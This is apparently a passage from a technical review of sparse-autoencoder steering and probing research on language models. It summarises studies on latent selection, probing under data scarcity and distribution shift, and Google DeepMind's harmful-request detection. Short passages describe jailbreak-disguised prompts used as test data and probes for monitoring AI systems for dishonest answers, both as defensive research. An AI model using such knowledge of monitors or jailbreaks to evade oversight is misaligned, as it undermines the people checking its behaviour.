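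A better latent or combination of latents may still exist. Arad and colleagues steered with one latent at a time and list this as a limitation. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) starts from feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several latents. In its tests, selecting only the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy. Latents whose directions were close to that of a probe for the behavior steered about equally well, which suggests that adding such split latents to the selection could help.

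### Interpretability scores and steering

People usually find a latent to steer with by reading its label, so it matters whether latents with accurate labels steer well. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token. For each SAE, they calculated the average auto-interpretability score and average steering score of 100 labelled latents, following AxBench's method for the steering scores.

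They used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of SAEs by interpretability score with the ranking by steering score. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of SAE pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.298, so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of this weak relationship came from sparsity. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was near zero or slightly negative for those with the most active latents. SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately tended to steer slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.20 between explained variance and steering score.

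Choosing individual latents by interpretability was no more successful. Keeping only the 10% with the highest interpretability scores lowered the average steering score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B. One latent labelled as the symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions had a perfect interpretability score but a steering score of 0.

Wang and colleagues proposed selecting latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. For the k most likely tokens, they define

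C_k = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over those k tokens)

and compute the change in C_k when they amplify a single latent after a neutral phrase. They used k = 1, which worked best. If the probability of the top token rises from 0.2 to 0.8, then C_1 falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. They looked for latents with large changes in either direction.

| Latents used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
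|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The abstract reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. The new criterion was better than the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%, based on the scores in the table. It did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design in the main comparison. Among the latents it selected, interpretability no longer measurably predicted steering (correlation 0.08).

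The size of these gains is uncertain because of how Wang and colleagues made the final selection. They formed several candidate sets for each SAE, some with as few as one latent, tested how well each set steered, and kept the best. The best of several small sets will usually beat the average latent, even if the criterion used to form the sets is uninformative. As with the output score, leaving out latents also means losing their concepts.

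Vague labels also make steering scores hard to interpret. One of the paper's examples of a latent that steers well has the label "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" and a steering score of 1.32. The steered sample is about The Body Shop planning to open a branch. Almost any sentence contains a word for an action, so a judge could find this concept in unsteered text. For a label this vague, a high score is little evidence that the latent did anything, and keeping the highest-scoring sets may favor such labels.

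### Matching latents to tags written by people

Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents by matching them to the tags that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, instead of asking a language model to describe each latent. They used eleven forums, on subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports, and combined each post with the comments from other users. Typical tags are "baseball" and "alcohol", which are much simpler than AxBench's "Layout attributes in a UI design context".

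For every latent and post, they computed the share of tokens on which the latent was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting the tag, and they tried thresholds from 5% to 95% for each pair of latent and tag. They then scored the predictions with a calibrated version of F1, a standard measure that combines how many tagged posts a classifier finds with how many of its predictions are right:

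F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct predictions, false alarms and missed posts. π is the share of posts with the tag, and the ordinary F1 has w = 1. Weighting by w gives an estimate of what the F1 would be if every tag appeared on the same share of posts, π₀, so that common and rare tags can be compared. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which makes false alarms greatly lower the score.

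For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One latent flags 40 of them and 10 other posts, and another flags only 20 of them but no other posts. The first latent has the higher ordinary F1, 0.80 against 0.57. With π₀ = 0.001, each false alarm counts about 53 times, so the first latent's score falls to 0.13 while the second's stays at 0.57. Users often leave out tags for subjects that a post mentions only briefly, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that a strict criterion helps by concentrating on posts mainly about the tagged subject. The ordinary F1 later also seemed to work reasonably well, perhaps because they had begun to exclude more rare tags.

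They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum. They steered layers 17 and 32 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B by clamping the chosen latent. For each pair, they tested 20 strengths on 20 AlpacaEval requests, using cross-validation to choose each strength on different replies from those used to score it. They had tuned the method only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, which left layer 17 and the other four forums as a check.

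In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen asked the model how to say "good evening" in French while amplifying the "alcohol" latent. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. On several forums, the SAE scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, which had reached around 0.6 on this model. On the concept rating alone, the SAE came close to prompting on the same tags, but its overall score stayed below prompting's. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge this despite their subtitle, *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*.

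### Better latents or easier concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen compared the SAE's scores on the Stack Exchange tags with LoRA's published scores on AxBench's concepts, without training LoRA on the tags. Their prompting scores were clearly higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, which they suggest may be because the model understands simple labels better. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, so the SAE is not shown to be as good as LoRA by matching LoRA's published score on easier concepts. The comparison with difference-in-means has the same problem, though they could have computed that baseline from the same tagged posts.

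They considered whether simpler labels had merely made the judge's task easier. That should have raised the concept ratings of the SAE and prompting about equally, but the SAE gained more and mostly closed the gap with prompting. They also compared latents selected by their method with random ones, using the Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected latents steered better, which is good evidence that the choice of latent matters, since the labels came from the same source.

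Their choice of concepts limits what we can conclude from this. They kept only the 50 closest matches between a latent and a tag, out of a huge number of possible pairs. AxBench's concepts also came from latents, but Wu and colleagues sampled them without checking whether each latent fitted its label. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs a latent for it, and a method that keeps only the best matches may not provide one.

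This may also explain an apparent conflict with SAE-A. Both methods choose latents by how well they detect labelled concepts, but SAE-A steered poorly, while Jørgensen and Hansen's latents steered well and did only slightly worse when chosen without the output score. SAE-A had to return a latent for each of the 500 concepts, even when the best match was poor, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could leave out any tag that no latent matched. A latent that matches a concept very closely may often be good at producing it as well as detecting it, even though the two abilities rarely go together in a random sample.

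Jørgensen and Hansen also misdescribe how AxBench set steering strength. Wu and colleagues state that they selected the steering factor "independently for every concept", but Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used the same strength for all latents, unlike their own study, which chose one for each pair. The newer study did test more strengths on more requests, which should make its choices more reliable. That difference probably explains little of the improvement, since the study's own test of 100 random Neuronpedia latents gave results largely consistent with AxBench's.

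Sparsity also didn't seem to matter much. The main experiments used very sparse SAEs, with about ten active latents per token, but SAEs with a higher L0 steered about as well. The choice of model may matter more. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B with a different public set of SAEs and did not manage to steer it well.

The judge may have underrated some of the steered replies. When steered with a latent for "cavalry", the model rewrote a sentence about a chicken to be about a horse, and the judge rated the concept 0. The judge also gave a 0 when a latent for "Spain" led the model to write a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects of the replies higher than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favored one method over another.

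### Newer methods and the gap with prompting

Other researchers have reproduced AxBench's prompting score. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 on the 9B model, almost the same as the original, with steering prompts that averaged 93 tokens. The best SAE result on AxBench's own concepts is 0.546, about half the prompting score, even with a filter and a more generous scoring method.

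Methods that train a steering vector for each concept have come much closer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined what a steering prompt does to a model's activations and tried to reproduce it. They took an answer that the model had written with the prompt, ran the model on the same answer without the prompt, and compared the activations token by token. The prompt changed the activations strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every token, so it cannot reproduce this pattern. Their method adjusts the strength to the activation h:

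h → h + α × λ(h) × z, where λ(h) = ReLU(h · w + b)

Here z is the steering vector, α sets the overall strength, and λ(h) determines how much of the vector each token receives. Training fits z, w and b either to match the activations the prompt produces or to make the prompted answer more likely. The training data can leave out answers where the prompt failed, so the method could in principle outperform the prompts it learns from.

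Heyman and Vandeputte report that the best versions of their method compare favorably with prompting on AxBench, as HyperSteer does. So by AxBench's measure, the best activation steering methods have roughly caught up with prompting. But Yang and colleagues included Heyman and Vandeputte's method in their wider evaluation, where no activation steering method expressed concepts better than prompting without causing more side effects.

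This progress does little to support the case for SAEs, because the new methods don't use SAE latents and need training examples for every concept. Heyman and Vandeputte's method also relies on prompting to create those examples. But their analysis suggests that some of the SAE's deficit comes from adding a constant vector at a single layer, which would limit even a perfect dictionary.

### Whether prompting is a fair rival

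On AxBench, prompting benefits from the instruction training that Jørgensen and Hansen mention, and also from the task itself. The requests have no particular connection to the concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also points out this weakness, along with the narrowness of concepts taken from SAE latents. The language model that writes the steering prompt has instructions to make replies mention the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context". A model that follows instructions can answer the question and add a sentence about the concept, whereas a constant vector pushes every token towards the concept.

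These advantages make prompting a poor baseline for judging the SAE's directions, since a model could have a good direction for rental services and still respond better to a written request to mention them. Other methods that add a single vector are a better comparison because they lack these advantages too. The SAE also lost to two of those methods, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1, so removing prompting from AxBench would not reverse the result.

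Jørgensen and Hansen accept that the comparison with prompting matters for most practical applications. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, so they consider it less useful in production and valuable mainly in research. For example, if amplifying a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, this confirms the label in a way that the latent's activity on existing text cannot.

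Activation steering might have a practical advantage where prompts are unreliable. Heyman and Vandeputte note that an attacker can override a prompt with their own instructions, and that for some behaviors it may be hard or impossible to write a prompt that works consistently. AxBench uses ordinary requests that don't conflict with the steering prompt, so it doesn't measure resistance to such attacks. On a test that did, an SAE would still have to compete with difference-in-means and trained vectors, which also act on the activations and so would share any advantage over prompting.

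## Probing 113 datasets under difficult conditions

AxBench tested concept detection on texts written by language models, and a word counter did almost as well as the best methods. Less than a month later, Kantamneni and colleagues published a test of detection on 113 existing datasets, in conditions where they thought SAEs had a good chance of winning. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025.

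### Why a few latents might beat thousands of activations

A sparse probe takes only a few latents as inputs, so it should pick up fewer accidental patterns than an ordinary probe. This matters most when there are few labelled examples. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has to learn about 3,500 weights, so with only 20 examples, countless sets of weights separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, and many of them will fail on new texts. Wrong labels make the problem worse, because a probe with that many weights can usually fit the mislabelled examples too.

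However, an SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and a sparse probe ignores most of the latents, so it has less information to work with. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAE probes to lose when labelled data were plentiful, but hypothesized that in harder conditions the advantage of meaningful inputs would outweigh the lost information.

### Datasets, classifiers and SAEs

Each dataset contains texts labeled with answers to a yes-or-no question. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a passage contains the phrase "living room", to harder ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, whether a place in New York is in Manhattan, or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

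The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best on average. The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation (PCA regression)
- nearest neighbors, which labels a text according to the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
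- small neural networks

They used only logistic regression for the SAE probes. After trying every available SAE at that layer, they found that dictionary size hardly mattered, while a higher L0 gave better probes. They then kept the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three sizes (about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents) and trained probes on 16 or 128 latents from each. They acknowledge that making these choices partly on test scores was a slight leak, which would have favored the SAEs.

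Kantamneni and colleagues' method of choosing latents may have held back their smaller probes. They ranked latents by the difference in mean value between positive and negative examples, which ignores the latents' scales, and these can vary widely. A latent that averages 50 on positive examples and 45 on negative ones would rank above one that is always 2 on positives and 0 on negatives, even though the second separates them perfectly. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out this weakness and add that, in Kantamneni and colleagues' own results, correcting for scale helped probes with fewer than 32 latents but larger ones didn't need it.

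### Would SAE probes improve a researcher's toolkit?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the five baseline methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, usually examples held back from training, and recorded its AUROC on separate test examples. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added, and took the difference between the two test scores as the benefit of the SAE probes. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

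An invented example shows why this is stricter than counting wins:

| Dataset | Baseline, validation | SAE, validation | Method chosen | Baseline, test | SAE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.85 | SAE | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.83 | SAE | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.81 | Baseline | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.76 | Baseline | 0.80 | 0.73 |

SAE probes are a useful addition only if we can tell beforehand where they will score higher. In this example, the SAE probe has the better test score on two of the four datasets, A and C. If we knew this beforehand, we could use it on those two and raise the average from 0.80 to about 0.82. But we have only the validation scores, and the SAE probe's are higher on A and B. If we use it on those two, the gain on A and the loss on B cancel out, and the average stays at 0.80.

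With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the pool slightly lowered the average test score.

The researchers acknowledge that this procedure may put SAEs at a disadvantage, because adding several SAE probes at once made it more likely that one would do well on the validation data by luck. But when they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, without the selection step, the SAE probes still had lower average scores in every condition.

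### The four difficult conditions

| Condition | What the researchers varied | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | The pool with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | The pool with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0% to 50% | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |
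| Covariate shift | Test texts that differ from the training texts, for 8 datasets | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |

In the first three conditions, SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting.

With only two or three examples, the researchers had none to spare for validation, so they chose between methods by training score. Most methods scored perfectly on such small samples, and the researchers broke ties in favor of the SAE. The test at these sizes was therefore close to a direct comparison between an SAE probe and a baseline, and the SAE probe did no better on average. With imbalanced classes, SAE probes had the best validation scores mostly at the extreme ratios, and again there was no average gain. In some settings the procedure chose an SAE probe for as many as 40 datasets, so SAEs had many chances to improve the results.

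In the tests with noisy labels, the validation labels were noisy too, so the researchers compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary. The SAE probe did better in many individual cases but not on average. At the highest noise level, half the labels were flipped, which left them with no information, so any win was due to chance.

The researchers repeated these three tests, and the one with plentiful data, on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no advantage for SAEs. But the Llama SAE had an L0 of only 55, and a higher L0 had given better probes on Gemma, so this was probably a weaker test of what SAEs can do.

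### The living room latent

Under covariate shift, the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, but the question stays the same. The researchers translated the test texts of three datasets into other languages. For three datasets about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. For the last two, on grammar and logical entailment, they used more extreme versions that already existed. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

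To find out why, they looked at the dataset about the phrase "living room". One latent separated the English texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but reached only 0.64 on the French translations. They had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

They also tested whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. On each of three datasets, they took the eight latents that differed most between the classes, had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by how relevant their labels were, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than the drop the shift had caused, and did not help on the third. On the French texts, the best of the eight latents was the one o1 had ranked last, with a label about laboratory equipment, and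 the researchers did not find out why.

They had noticed the language problem in an earlier blog post, where a latent for "control group" was also inactive on translations. They blamed the SAEs' mostly English training data and reported that SAE and baseline probes did about equally well on most other shifts. The translation results may therefore reflect Google's training data for these SAEs more than a weakness of SAEs in general. But the baseline probes also learned from English examples, and they did better on the translations.

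### Finding flaws in datasets

SAEs looked more promising for finding out what a classifier had learned. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether ChatGPT or a person wrote a text, and a single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82. This latent was active mainly on periods and other punctuation. The researchers checked the last token of each text and found that the AI texts were more likely to end with a period and the human texts with a space. A probe could therefore do well on this dataset without detecting anything else about how AI writes.

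The latent's automatic label was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", which doesn't reveal the problem. The researchers found the problem by looking at the tokens that activated the latent. Neel Nanda, the senior author, then suggested doing the same with an ordinary probe. They ran the logistic regression probe over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text, and its highest scores were also mostly on punctuation.

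Another latent appeared to find mistakes in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It was active on ungrammatical text, including sentences labelled as grammatical, such as "He will can go". Ordinary logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences, such as "In front of them happen". To estimate how common such errors were, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority verdict, which disagreed with 25% of the original labels. An earlier check by human judges had found 13% disagreement. The researchers noted in the earlier post that the language models' verdicts also depended on the wording of the prompt, so the 25% is a rough estimate.

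The SAE kept one advantage on CoLA. On the sentences where the language models' labels differed from the dataset's, the single latent matched the models' labels most often, followed by the 128-latent probe, with logistic regression well behind. All three had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. It is therefore better suited to flagging suspicious labels than to judging grammar. The latent was also strongly active on "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English.

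### Probes that read the whole text

The probes described so far used only the last token, although the relevant word may come much earlier. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting text about bioweapons. Their SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, and their ordinary probes used the maximum of each entry of the activation vector over the same tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues considered the ordinary probes a weak baseline, since single entries are rarely meaningful.

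They built a stronger one, an attention-based probe, which learns two vectors, q and v:

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The product xₜ · v measures how strongly the token suggests the concept, and xₜ · q determines how much weight the token gets. Suppose a text has three tokens, with xₜ · v equal to 0, 1 and 3, and xₜ · q equal to 0, 0 and 2. The weights are then about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the score is about 2.5. A plain average would give about 1.3, because the two less relevant tokens would count as much as the third.

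The table shows results for three datasets and the average over all 46 for which Kantamneni and colleagues list scores. The SAE probes use 128 latents from an SAE with an L0 of 408.

| Probe | Hate speech | Places in Manhattan | Journalists | Average of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.722 | 0.780 | 0.961 | 0.934 |
| SAE, last token | 0.674 | 0.745 | 0.939 | 0.919 |
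| SAE, maximum over tokens | 0.788 | 0.805 | 0.875 | 0.924 |
| Attention-based probe | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.935 | 0.940 |

Taking the maximum over all tokens raised the SAE's win rate against last-token baselines from 2.2% of datasets to 19.6%. But it still averaged lower than logistic regression on the last token, because it did much worse on some datasets, such as the one about journalists. When the researchers added attention-based probes to the baselines and chose between methods by validation score, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although the paper gives the sample size as 60 datasets. With so few wins, the exact rates are uncertain.

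### How a positive result turned negative

Kantamneni and Engels had first presented the project in a blog post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" It covered just over 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes beat logistic regression on about 40% of the datasets, and with more noise on over 60%. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to the toolkit. They later added a note at the top saying that their results had become "substantially more negative".

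*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the gains disappeared, which the researchers found "discouraging because we really wanted SAEs to win!" They had been excited about winning on some very noisy datasets, but when they chose methods by validation score instead of looking at the test scores, they could not reliably tell where the SAE would win. The ordinary probe also revealed the punctuation shortcut, and the attention-based probe removed much of the SAE's gain from reading whole texts.

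Stronger baselines don't explain the whole reversal, because the label noise test used logistic regression as the baseline in both the post and the paper. Between the two, the researchers almost doubled the number of datasets, switched from an SAE with one million latents to one with 16,000, and reported average differences instead of only counting wins. In the post, the clearest wins under label noise were on datasets where the task was to detect whether a text contains a certain phrase. An SAE often has a latent for exactly that phrase, so it may still have an advantage when labels are noisy and the concept is this simple.

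Kantamneni and Engels' main lesson was that researchers should put as much effort into the baselines as into the new method. They also came to doubt that better reconstruction makes SAEs more useful. When they compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B, the newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The researchers still thought the best case for SAEs was in tasks like finding flaws in datasets. Latents were much easier to use for this than ordinary probes, because tools such as Neuronpedia already existed. An ordinary probe might also miss a shortcut that was only the second or third most important clue, whereas people could inspect an SAE probe's latents one by one. They suggested testing whether people with little time find more of these flaws when they use SAEs.

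### What the result leaves open

Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as a single data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs. They note that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, that better SAE probes might beat the baselines, and that SAEs may help with other tasks. Even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a small advantage.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, makes a similar point about sparse probing in general. He expects that sparse probes might not generalize much better than ordinary ones, even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts. A reader of the *Takeaways* post argued that an ideal SAE could lose because the model may not represent a concept as a single feature at layer 20, or because the concept may combine many features. An ordinary probe can then add up many weak clues, while a sparse probe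 has only a few latents. The reader proposed letting every method choose among several layers. The person who replied agreed that using one layer somewhat favored ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference.

Artificial data can separate these explanations because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), logistic regression probes detected these features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. A perfect SAE would have had a latent for every feature and scored close to 1, so the gap came from flaws in the SAEs. But the probes had plenty of labelled data, so the result does not show which method would work better when labels are scarce.

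### Later tests of SAE probes

An SAE can keep most of the relevant information without having a good latent for each concept. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts protein structure. An ordinary probe detected strands, one type of structure, with an F1 of 0.82, while the best single latent reached 0.51. But in the main part of the model, a probe that used all the latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance. In image models, the SAE probes in *SwordBench* (2026) consistently did worse than linear probes on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images.

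The evidence on scarce data is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-$N$ Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) compared SAE latents with raw activations for predicting the effects of mutations. With 8 training examples for a green fluorescent protein, predictions from latents had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the measured effects, compared with 0.06 for raw activations, a difference smaller than the margin of error. With 384 examples, the correlations were 0.56 for latents and 0.49 for raw activations. On some other proteins, raw activations did as well as latents or better.

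Someone monitoring an AI system for rare misbehavior may have a handful of positive examples and thousands of negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested linear, attention-based and SAE probes for spam and dishonest answers under such an imbalance, which is more extreme than any Kantamneni and colleagues tested. When there were only one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negative ones instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05. Adding spam messages written by GPT-4o mini also helped, up to a point. SAE probes kept improving even when these messages increased the number of positive examples 10 or 20 times, while some other probes got worse.

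In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI found that SAE-based probes did outperform probes on raw activations when little computing power was available during monitoring. With more computing power, asking the model was a reasonable alternative, although probes could do much better with enough training data.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is the most detailed counter-result. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, built a filter for the Japanese technology company Rakuten that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train the filter on artificial messages, though it would be used on real ones in English and Japanese. The SAE probes found more of the personal information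 in real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention-based probes. They also generally did better when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled part of the training data.

This conflicts with the results of Kantamneni and colleagues on shifted data, and with Google DeepMind's on harmful requests. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including a larger difference between training and test data, a smaller SAE dictionary and the need to classify every token instead of a whole text. Goodfire also trained its SAE on both English and Japanese text, which may have avoided the problem with the "living room" latent. Its SAE probes did not beat ordinary ones on English messages like those in the training data.

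*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against blaming such conflicts on a single cause, because studies differ in how they combine tokens, select latents and build their baselines. Goodfire's result also comes from one task, and Kantamneni and colleagues learned to distrust wins on a single task. Goodfire did include a strong baseline, a small language model called DeBERTa, fine-tuned for the task. DeBERTa found as many exact matches as the SAE probes and more partial ones, so adding SAE probes to a toolkit that included fine-tuning would not have improved detection. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes anyway. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend, since a company can add new ones to the same model at almost no extra cost and without affecting existing ones.

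## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests and its change of priorities

Kantamneni and colleagues used a different kind of text for testing than for training in only eight of their 113 datasets. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind centered their study on that condition, using the practical task of recognizing when someone asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. They published the results in a March 2025 blog post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Two of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on the probing paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

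### Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes

The harmful prompts in the training data came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for testing AI safety, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The final test instead used harmful requests from another collection, AdvBench, prompts that look harmful but aren't, and Google's internal chat data. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution (OOD) test because its examples differ in kind from the training data.

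Smith and colleagues also disguised many of the prompts. They added jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, to some of the harmful ones. They still labeled these prompts harmful even if the jailbreak worked. They made other prompts harmless without removing the harmful text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The training data used four of the jailbreaks and the OOD test used two others. The harmless disguises also differed between the two sets. A probe that had only learned to recognize dangerous words, or one particular jailbreak, would therefore do badly on the OOD prompts. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and the OOD test 3,850.

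The activations came from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Taking maximum values over all the tokens in a prompt generally worked best, but using only the token that marks the end of the user's message worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about harmfulness at that token.

Like Kantamneni and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team expected a probe that used only a few latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and therefore do better on new kinds of prompts. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE had one latent or a small group of latents for each concept.

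### Nearly perfect linear probes

The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. Smith and colleagues had not expected such a good result on a task that seemed complex.

Probes with a single SAE latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes with more latents (about 5 according to the post's detailed results, about 20 according to its summary) did almost perfectly on prompts like the training data. But they did distinctly worse on the OOD prompts, while the ordinary probe's score hardly changed, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

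The way Smith and colleagues chose the latents probably doesn't explain the drop, because they got similar results with two methods. One ranked latents by the difference in their mean values. The other trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and kept the latents whose weights stayed nonzero.

The ordinary probe was so close to perfect that SAE probes could at best tie with it. Smith and colleagues would still have counted a close result in favor of SAEs if the SAE probes worked in a noticeably different way. In an exchange that Marks copied under the post, Nanda wrote that he would have been happy with a slightly lower score, but that a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also said his team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved.

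SAEs also contributed to the ordinary probe's success. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. This led the researchers to notice that the harmful prompts were all instructions, whereas the Alpaca prompts included questions. They removed such differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and generalized less well. Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar flaw by using an ordinary probe, so SAEs may not have been necessary, but Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the problem without SAEs.

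### Information missing from the reconstruction

An SAE probe can fail because it uses too few latents or because the whole SAE lacks the necessary information. To separate these causes, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. These probes can use everything the SAE captures. The table shows how far they fell short of probes trained on x.

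| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.95 on the OOD prompts. That probe would rank a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one in about 1 of 20 comparisons, while the probe on x would do so in about 1 of 1,000. Smith and colleagues took this as a sign that SAEs discard information about harmful intent.

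A loss like this can go unnoticed until the prompts change. Suppose, for example, that the activation contains a true sign of harm, t, and an accidental one, s. In the training data, both are 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The SAE reproduces s but drops t. A probe on x might use t + s, while a probe on x̂ can use only s, and both separate the training prompts perfectly. If t still tracks harm on new prompts but s is random, t + s has an AUROC of 0.875, while s alone has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

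The SAE's reconstructions might also have kept a weak trace of t that the probe did not learn to use, because s was enough to classify the training prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts could have shown whether the information was still there.

### SAEs trained on chat data

Google had trained the original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models on general text, formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that these SAEs lacked latents for concepts specific to conversations. They trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches improved the SAE probes by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap with the ordinary probe.

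Further changes made no significant difference. In one, the researchers reset some latents to random values before fine-tuning, so that these could learn new concepts. In another, they added the probing prompts to the SAE's training data, which should have helped if the SAEs had simply lacked examples of harmful requests. The researchers caution that their setup may have been too noisy to reveal small improvements.

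### Whether a better SAE would have won

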